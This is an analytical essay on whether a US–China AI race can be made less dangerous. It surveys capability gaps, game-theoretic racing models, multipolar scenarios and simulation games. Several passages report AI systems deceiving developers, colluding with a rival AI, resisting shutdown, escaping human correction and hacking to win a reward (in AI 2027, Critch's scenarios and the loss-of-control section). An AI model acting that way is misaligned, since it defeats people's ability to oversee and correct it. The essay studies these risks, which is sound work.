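# A world of several AI powers, and whether US–China talks could make an AI arms race less dangerous

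## The countries and companies in the race, and the terms used to describe it

The "AI race" is the common name for the competition among companies and governments to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Nearly all the serious contenders are in the United States and China. Frontier systems are models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. An AI power is a state that can build such systems or stay close behind, alone or together with its companies. A multipolar AI world has several AI powers, none able to dictate to the rest. Many researchers and officials fear that rivals in such a world will rush to outdo each other, making an accident, a war or a system that humans cannot correct more likely. This added danger is called arms-race risk. Washington and Beijing have begun to respond to it. After a summit in September 2026, VOA, the American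 state broadcaster, reported that they had agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents.

### Who builds frontier systems, and how governments act on them

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI make the strongest models. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that every model to top its capability index since 2023 came from the United States. On another index, kept by the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in late November 2026 with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

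China's developers include the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and a handful of start-ups, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. Most of them let anyone download their best models, which makes the models popular but brings the companies little revenue. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the six leading Chinese firms together take in about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that America has roughly sixteen times China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu together. France, home of the developer Mistral AI, and the United Arab Emirates are further behind, as are countries such as Saudi Arabia and India that hope to find a niche.

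Chips are Washington's strongest source of leverage in the AI race. Training a frontier system takes huge numbers of specialised processors, and developers most want those from Nvidia, an American company. The US government bars Chinese buyers from the most advanced ones, with some exceptions. Chinese companies have responded by smuggling chips and renting processors in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Commerce Department has since tightened the rental rules, Tom's Hardware reports. Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases because of a chip shortage, and DeepSeek is moving its software to processors from the Chinese maker Huawei.

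Both governments also spend money, much of it on chip factories. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $39 billion for them, and China has run a national chip investment fund since 2014. Private companies pay for most of the American boom in data centres. Both governments can also compel companies to help them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, and the US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. A company and its government remain separate actors with separate aims, but those laws give a rival some reason to treat them as one.

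### How close the followers are

Most published measurements of the capability gap between leader and follower concern open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers.

Epoch AI measured the lag of open-weight models with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in a study covering 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure uses a lenient rule, which counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the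 scores. If the open model's estimated score must be higher than the older leader's, the lag is six months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models only on hacking. In July 2026 its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer exercises, which require a complete attack on a simulated company network, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

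Other measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. The newest cyber figure, from October, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
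| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models, since 2023 | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, cyber only | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6–7 months |

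Epoch's estimate of four months and AISI's of four to seven are only rough measures of China's lag behind the United States. Open models and Chinese models are overlapping but different groups, since Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its own closed. AISI's range covers two models and one kind of skill, and AISI warns against drawing inferences about other capabilities. Release dates also mislead because American companies do not always release their strongest systems, so the gap between the two countries' internal systems could be larger than the gap between their released ones.

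The choice of test matters at least as much. V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are unpublished. Epoch's researchers suggest that this may be because open-weight developers tune their models harder to the public tests. CAISI has an interest in the result, since its parent agency, NIST, calls it a key part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Still, the British testers found the same four-month lag when they tested GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks.

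Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how widely reasonable assessments of the same model can differ. It beat the best American systems in a ranking for front-end coding (building what users see on a website), and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the lead was gone. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of writing software exploits, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the target runs, in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in about 20.

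By the autumn most signs pointed to a gap that was holding or widening. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that it could reach nine months, but that is a journalist's projection from tighter chip rules, not a measurement. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at around 3 percent, a record low. That figure is a difference in performance, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast scores on the same tests rise.

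Followers also stay close partly by learning from the leader. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, while several Chinese labs dispute that distillation explains their progress. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though probably not by the full factor of ten. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also counts the other benefits of coming second, such as copying techniques that have already worked. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American work. If that is roughly right, the speed of Chinese progress depends in part on the speed of American progress.

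### Three different races

People use "the AI race" for at least three contests, and a lag of six months means something different in each.

One race is commercial. Companies compete for customers, who won't necessarily choose the best model. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and placed above it in a broad ranking of text answers, and buyers could also run it on their own machines. For many offices, a cheap model that equals last winter's leader is the better purchase. This competition has no end point, and several sellers can prosper at once. Epoch AI says Chinese developers may be aiming for low prices more than for the frontier, in which case the two sides have different goals.

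Military competition is about what armed forces can do with AI. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), strategists expect coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. These are forecasts, not weapons in service. The military and commercial contests already overlap in hacking. Kimi K3, which is on general sale, completed the whole simulated attack on its own in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

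The third contest is the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Amadori and colleagues count Meta and Alibaba among the companies that now aim for it, along with firms whose main purpose is to build it. It is a race in the strict sense because of a belief they call the dominance doctrine. This doctrine holds that AI systems will at some point do most AI research themselves. Progress would then no longer be limited by the speed of human researchers, so whoever got there first would pull further ahead every month, even from a small head start. The leader would turn that advantage into weapons and could disarm everyone else with little loss to itself.

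Two other camps reject a step in that argument. Adherents of the extinction doctrine agree that progress will be fast but expect loss of control, an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. They think whoever gets there first would lose along with everyone else. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without giving any state overwhelming power, so they see no point at which anyone wins the race. No experiment has settled which camp is right, and much of the disagreement about racing is about that question.

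American political debate tends not to distinguish between the three contests. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, has said of a lead of six to nine months that "every month counts". That is close to literally true if the dominance doctrine is right, but a considerable exaggeration if the contest is for market share. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. The terms are also confusing, because the Trump administration now says "super intelligence" for AI in general, so its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China need not be about superintelligence in the narrower sense.

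### Terms from game theory and security studies

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its basic concept is the stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Driving on the left is stable in Britain because a driver who switched alone would risk a crash, and driving on the right is stable in France for the same reason. A stable outcome can be a bad one, and people can be stuck in it even if they would all prefer to change together.

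In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses, so no outcome is better for both. Two children dividing a chocolate bar are in this position, since each square one of them eats leaves less for the other. But if they might drop the bar in the mud while fighting over it, the game is no longer zero-sum, because both want to avoid that even though they still disagree about how to divide the bar.

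The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Two cafés on the same street face this problem when deciding whether to open on Sundays. Opening brings a café all the street's customers if its neighbour stays shut, and keeps it from losing regulars if its neighbour opens. So both open and share the customers they would have had anyway, and neither owner gets a day off. A promise to close does not solve the problem by itself, because each owner would still gain by opening.

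A trust game, also called a stag hunt, differs in that restraint is the best choice if the other side is restrained, and racing is best only if the other side races. Panic buying works the same way. Shoppers have no reason to hoard toilet paper if they are sure nobody else will, but they do if they expect others to clear the shelves. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what people believe about each other. The older name, stag hunt, comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

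Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that global AI competition is a stag hunt. They contrast it with the contest in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, usually called chicken, in which two drivers speed towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. They reason from the kind of good AI is: one country's use of a model does not use it up, though its owner can withhold it. But a stag hunt is usually defined by how each player ranks the possible outcomes. Their conclusion therefore holds only if both governments would prefer mutual restraint to winning, which the nature of the good cannot establish.

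The security dilemma, a term from the study of international relations, is a process in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the second responds in kind. Heavy cars have a similar effect. A family buys one to be safer in a crash, which makes a crash more dangerous for people in small cars, so some of them buy heavy cars too, even though nobody meant any harm. Between states, a defensive step and a hostile one can look identical from outside. A chip rule that officials in Washington regard as protecting a narrow lead may look to officials in Beijing like a plan to keep China weak permanently.

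## How a world with several uncoordinated AI powers could go

In a world with several AI powers, one could pull so far ahead that the others have to accept its terms, or the followers could stay close enough that no power can ever dictate terms. Which happens depends mostly on how fast AI progresses, how long the leader's head start is, how easily followers can copy or steal its work, and who controls the chips.

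### What decides between one dominant power and several

The faster AI progresses, the more a given lead matters. Today a follower six months behind has a somewhat weaker model. If AI systems took over AI research and made progress ten times as fast, a follower six months behind would lack the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that two projects are unlikely to be moving from human-level AI to superintelligence at the same time if the step takes days or weeks, but that several plausibly could be if it takes many years.

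Nobody knows whether such an acceleration will come. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that it could extend from software to chip design and manufacture. They cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the world will probably see a century of technological progress in a decade unless countries agree to slow down. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything.

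Theft can shorten a country's lead in AI because a trained model is a file, and a spy who copies it immediately gets what the leader spent months making. If the stolen model can do AI research, the thief can also use it to develop the next one, provided there are enough chips to run many copies. Some analysts therefore expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

By contrast, America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power would matter even more if AI did the research, because more chips could run more automated researchers. But a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Many groups may want to try, since a 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working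 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks. Chip controls can therefore delay the emergence of more AI powers, but they probably can't prevent it permanently.

### Economic competition that nobody steers

In chapter 11 of his book, Bostrom considers what happens if several projects reach advanced AI at about the same time and none can stop the rest. His main concern is economic. A company could copy a digital worker in minutes, and would keep making copies for as long as each one earned more than it cost to run. The supply of labour would grow until wages fell to that running cost, which may be far below what a person needs to live on.

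Bostrom compares people in this position to horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply. Unlike horses, people can own property, so anyone with shares or land might become very rich, while everyone else would depend on charity or the state. Over a longer period, competition would favour the digital minds that worked most efficiently, whether or not their lives contained anything of value.

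He doubts that this world would stay divided. A later breakthrough could give one power the decisive lead that nobody had the first time. The powers could also unite by treaty, and advanced AI might help by making promises easier to enforce.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario in which economic competition ends worse, even if no one intends harm. Companies first buy software that advises their managers. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Automated firms in construction, materials and robotics then trade more and more with one another, faster than people can follow, until they need nothing from anyone else.

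For a while nearly everybody benefits. Goods are cheap, workers who lose their jobs get generous payouts, and nobody can prove in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people realise that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on those firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms then use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

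Critch retells the story with different details to show that they don't change the ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the automated firms, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group will get there whoever is in front, even if one person wanders off for a while, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one member. Similarly, making one company's AI safe would not be enough, and competitors would also have to agree on a way to reduce the pressure on all of them.

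It's not obvious, though, why an AI system that faithfully served a company's owners would let them run out of water. Keeping people alive would cost very little compared with the wealth of such an economy, so the story may depend on AI systems that don't do what their owners want. One answer is that owners could give up control gradually. A board that meets its automated chief executive every week might lose business to companies whose boards never do, so it cancels the meetings even though it wishes every board would keep them. This prisoner's dilemma makes a gradual loss of control believable, but the further step to extinction remains the weakest part of the story.

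Critch also describes a much faster disaster, which he calls a flash war. Two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens to answer any attack with annihilation. Then a system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. Everyone dies, either because the machines retaliate automatically or, in another version, because people believe the report and retaliate. Better detectors would reduce this danger, and so would a trusted way for the two governments to check an alarm with each other before acting on it.

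### A sprint between two states, and a stand-off held by sabotage

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a race between the United States and China. An invented American company, OpenBrain, uses its models to do AI research, which speeds up its progress. China, short of chips, pools the work of its developers and steals one of OpenBrain's models. The US government responds by tightening security and working more closely with the company. China's project is about two months behind when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is deceiving them.

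A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the system because it fears losing the lead. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it, and the American and Chinese AIs reach a deal at the expense of both countries' people. Once robots can run the economy, the AI kills everyone. In the other ending, the committee shuts the suspect system down and rebuilds from an older model that is easier to understand. The committee also takes other American companies' computing power to keep the lead. People survive, but a handful of them hold enormous power.

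The committee's choice is hard mainly because the lead is so short. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months and still be ahead, but in the story even a brief pause might let China take the lead. Theft narrows the gap and so makes the leader less willing to be careful, which neither side would want.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would try to stop such a sprint if they saw a rival nearing superintelligence. A state might begin by spying and quietly corrupting training runs, then attack power supplies and cooling systems with malicious code, and finally bomb data centres. Because every AI power would expect this, none would make an open bid for dominance. They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments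 make clear what would trigger each kind of attack, build data centres away from cities and let others inspect some of their work.

The main objection is that the threat of sabotage may not be believable when it is needed. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas sabotage has to come before any attack, in response to research that may look much like last month's. Rendall and colleagues point out that the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and find it hard to imagine either going to war over apparently harmless work. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a determined programme.

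They do not rule out an attack, however. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A little sabotage might be enough early on, but that is when a government has the least reason to attack. It has the most reason when a rival is about to pull far ahead, and by then sabotage may no longer work and bombing could lead to nuclear war. Threats of sabotage might still discourage the most open bids for dominance, but they are a poor basis for lasting stability.

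### Slower coexistence

The powers could also coexist without a showdown if AI progress is steady but not explosive, as adherents of the replacement doctrine expect. Companies and armies would adopt each new system over years, followers would catch up before the leader could use its lead to disarm them, and nuclear weapons would still deter attacks. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome could protect nuclear forces. The rivalry would go on much as great-power rivalries usually do, with crises and spying but no final winner.

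AI might even improve relations among these powers, and Rendall and colleagues list several ways it could. AI-driven growth could make resources less scarce. AI could also help to monitor arms-control agreements and help governments to make binding promises, and it might be less likely than people to misread a rival in a crisis. These benefits aren't guaranteed, because the same capabilities could also help states to find targets and make binding threats.

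Coexistence could also break down later. If progress sped up sharply after ten calm years, the same leads and fears would return. A slow start would still give governments time to learn what dangerous AI development looks like and agree on what to do about it.

### Being overtaken, starting a war and losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that an American race for superintelligence would carry three risks. One is that the United States could lose. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think an American race might persuade it to start.

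Another possible outcome is war. An AI race would speed up military automation and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Several states have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but weaker states that are losing ground may be tempted to automate launch decisions. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system.

Uncertainty about the balance of power adds to the danger. Governments can't count a rival's AI capabilities the way they count missile silos by satellite, and a secret cyberattack may already have disabled weapons that their owner thinks still work. Two governments could each believe they would win a war. Both could also fear that the balance was about to turn against them, perhaps because a rival's AI might soon find their submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a missile defence with no gaps. Even mistaken fears could make leaders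 quicker to attack.

The remaining risk is loss of control, which has no real parallel in earlier arms races. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. Rendall and colleagues argue that current systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, citing the incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A superintelligence might harm people without hating them, just because it needed the same resources. It would also have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could achieve little once it was off.

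Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, though not necessarily superintelligent, would emerge by 2043. The survey measures opinion about something nobody has seen, so it mainly shows that the worry is common in the field.

Racing makes loss of control more likely. It shortens the time available for safety research, draws people and money away from it, and encourages secrecy, so one country's solution may never reach another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also fear that officials might tolerate a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

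These dangers also make one another worse. Fear of being overtaken might lead a government to attack early or deploy a system it doesn't fully trust. People disagree about whether coming first would bring lasting dominance, and the case against racing is strongest if it wouldn't.

### Whether several powers are safer than one

A world with one dominant power might seem safer than one with several competing powers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a comfortable lead and then use part of it to work on safety. He also expected China to accept a deal once it was clear that China could not win. Bostrom calls a world with one decision-maker at the top a singleton. That decision-maker could be a conquering state, a world government, or a treaty organisation strong enough to enforce its rules. Any of these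 could stop a race by forbidding it.

One argument for having several powers is that if a single dominant power went wrong, nobody outside could correct it. Rendall and colleagues also note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home, because a ruler with AI police and AI soldiers would need far less cooperation from other people. Amadori and colleagues likewise doubt that a winning state could be sure of its own internal stability. With several powers, people have somewhere else to go, and a bad idea in one country doesn't become law for the whole world. One power's AI might also help contain another's that got out of control.

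The counterargument is that more powers mean more chances to make a fatal mistake. Suppose each power deploys one very advanced system, and each system has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe that nobody can contain. With *n* systems, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10 percent, four systems raise the risk to about 34 percent.

That calculation overestimates the risk if the powers share safety techniques or can contain one another's failures. It also overstates how much each additional power adds to the risk if every system has the same flaw, because the systems would then tend to fail together. But it may underestimate the risk by treating *p* as fixed, since competition could make each system more dangerous. Disagreement can be dangerous even if every government is careful. If ten governments disagree about whether a system is safe, the most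 optimistic one will deploy it, and the others will share the consequences. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Whether it is safer to have few AI projects or many depends largely on how hard advanced AI is to control. If it is very hard, every additional project is a serious danger, so fewer would be safer. If it is fairly easy, the main danger is what people will do with the power AI gives them, so it is better to spread that power out.

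Even if a world with one dominant power would turn out well, that is a weak reason to try to become that power, because a country would first have to win a race, with all its risks of haste and war. Rendall and colleagues raise this problem with Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that China would neither attack before losing nor refuse the terms it was offered afterwards, and that Washington would actually use its lead to make AI safe.

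### What players did in 43 simulated races

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about a race to superintelligence, between September 2020 and July 2024, and reviewed them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Most games had 8 to 12 players, usually split into four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country.

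Each turn of the game represents two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or hacking a rival, and decides how to divide its research between making AI more powerful and making it safer. It can keep these choices secret. The facilitator then works out what happens, often using dice. The most advanced AI systems in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and whether they turn out to be safe depends partly on dice rolls.

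Several teams often developed such a system in the final turn, so there was no single winner. Each team then rolled dice separately to determine whether its system was safe, and a single failure meant a bad ending for everyone. Theft was among the most common events across all the games, and players who had led throughout were often shocked to lose their secrets near the end. The facilitators also found that one bloc was often ahead in AI while the other was ahead in hacking, so the AI leader could suddenly lose its advantage.

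In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players usually used cyberattacks, sometimes troops, and in a few games nuclear weapons. In about a third of the more recent games, the Chinese team invaded Taiwan, largely because of its chip factories. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the other side more hostile. This pattern resembles the stand-off that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, except that the threat of attack often failed to deter the leader.

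Agreements were rare and fragile. When the teams signed a treaty to slow AI development or pursue it jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Cheating was harder when teams had put more work into verification. The best endings generally came when players recognised the danger early and built trust over several turns. Last-minute negotiations usually failed.

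Gruetzemacher and colleagues came away more worried about war. They also came to think it critical to promise that each side could keep its own system of government, because players who expected to live under a rival's rules had little reason to let the rival finish. They grew more accepting of a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. The players representing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, but most players came from Europe and North America, so this finding may reflect how Westerners imagine the Chinese government more than how it would behave.

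The games have other limits as evidence. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and then wrote the study with a fourth author. They had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the rest. Many players worked on AI or were training to, and the five games played at conferences all took place at events of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI catastrophe is common. The designers deliberately made progress fast, built in a race and gave teams conditions for victory, and they acknowledge that the game is implicitly zero-sum. The 43 games therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a war or a loss of control is. They are more useful for showing how a plan can fail once other people react to it.

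In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy its most advanced system whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever chose to wait, though some had paused development earlier, often with good results. A government might be more careful than players, who lose nothing real when an imaginary world ends. The result is still striking, because most of the players knew the dangers and had often spent the afternoon warning other teams about them.

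## How racing lowers the winner's safety

Game theory can explain why no team in the simulated races chose to wait, without assuming that the teams were ignorant or malicious. If precautions take time and only the winner's system matters, a developer with a rival close behind may do better by taking a large risk than by letting the rival win.

### Capability minus safety

Much later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and picks a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers never finish, so their precautions don't matter.

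Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The winner's advantage, *e*, is how much worse off a team is if a rival wins safely than if it wins safely itself. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

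Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the gap between them is Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. If it chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI is safe with probability *s* and the follower values that outcome at 1 − *e*. The follower stays behind as long as

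*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. Any more safety would let the follower overtake it, and any less would add risk with no benefit.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the gap stays the same, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could then win only with safety just under 0.3, which is worth no more to it than losing (half of 0.6, or 0.3). If the leader tried for 0.8, the follower would overtake it, because winning with safety just under 0.5 is better for the follower than the 0.4 it would get from losing.

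People who want a large American lead and people who want better relations with China can both cite this formula, since a wider gap and lower enmity each make the leader safer. But a policy can improve one and worsen the other. If chip controls widened the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's, so how careful the leader can be depends on how much the follower fears the leader's victory.

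### More racers

To compare many possible races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is small, a team can easily make up for a lack of talent by skimping on safety. If μ is large, skimping gains it little. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
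|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the two strongest are likely to be closer in capability. With μ at 2, the average gap between them is 0.67 if there are two teams and 0.33 if there are five. Only one AI is ever finished in this model, so this effect is separate from the danger that several powers will each deploy a system that might fail. But if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues would still rather see teams merge in most cases.

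Gan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about speed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper, three companies share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. Each additional company makes the others more willing to hurry, because each bears a smaller share of the danger that its own speed creates.

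Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusts the strength of the competition until racing companies behave that way. Only the slower pace and the lower risk are results, and they depend heavily on an assumption about how fast safety researchers learn. If the same transition took less than about 13 months at full speed, Gan's method could not reproduce the assumed racing behaviour.

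### When knowing more about a rival helps

The table also shows that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that doesn't know its own capability might already be ahead, in which case cutting corners would only make its own victory more dangerous. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones know they need to cut corners to win.

Learning the rival's capability as well as one's own can raise or lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, a winner takes risks only if it is weak, and it wins only if its rivals are weak too, which is rare when μ is high. If every team knows every team's capability, even two very strong teams will skimp on safety when they are close. But a follower who learns that it is far behind has little reason to take risks, so the leader can be careful too. With enmity of 1 and μ at 2, full knowledge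 raises the risk from 33% to 42%. With enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. The decisiveness of the race, *m*, measures how much a small lead matters. A side whose score is *d* ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), so a lead of 0.3 gives it a 57% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 95% chance if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skimping on safety is more likely to change the result.

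They find that telling two states their own capabilities never lowers the average risk across many possible races. Telling each state its rival's capability as well lowers the average risk when decisiveness is low and raises it when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, the effect changes from lowering risk to raising it at a decisiveness of 6. In any particular race, revealing a wide capability gap makes both sides more cautious, while revealing a narrow one encourages them to cut corners on safety.

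Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases. In the 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without showing what it had, and the United States, thinking it was far behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Most countries without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and don't try to catch up. In 1957 the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed publicly that the space race was close, and the American space programme sped up. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and its neighbours did not start any.

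These cases fit the model, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to test it. Some also concern how much countries built rather than how carefully. Countries also have other reasons to stay out of a nuclear arms race, including treaties and the threat of retaliation.

The atomic bomb is a better example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell whether a little extra effort would matter. By 1942 American officials could forecast roughly when a bomb would be ready, and they spent heavily on it. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but some were still worried when the first test went ahead. If AI follows the same pattern, information about a rival's progress could calm the race now but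 make it more dangerous later, once the remaining steps are clear.

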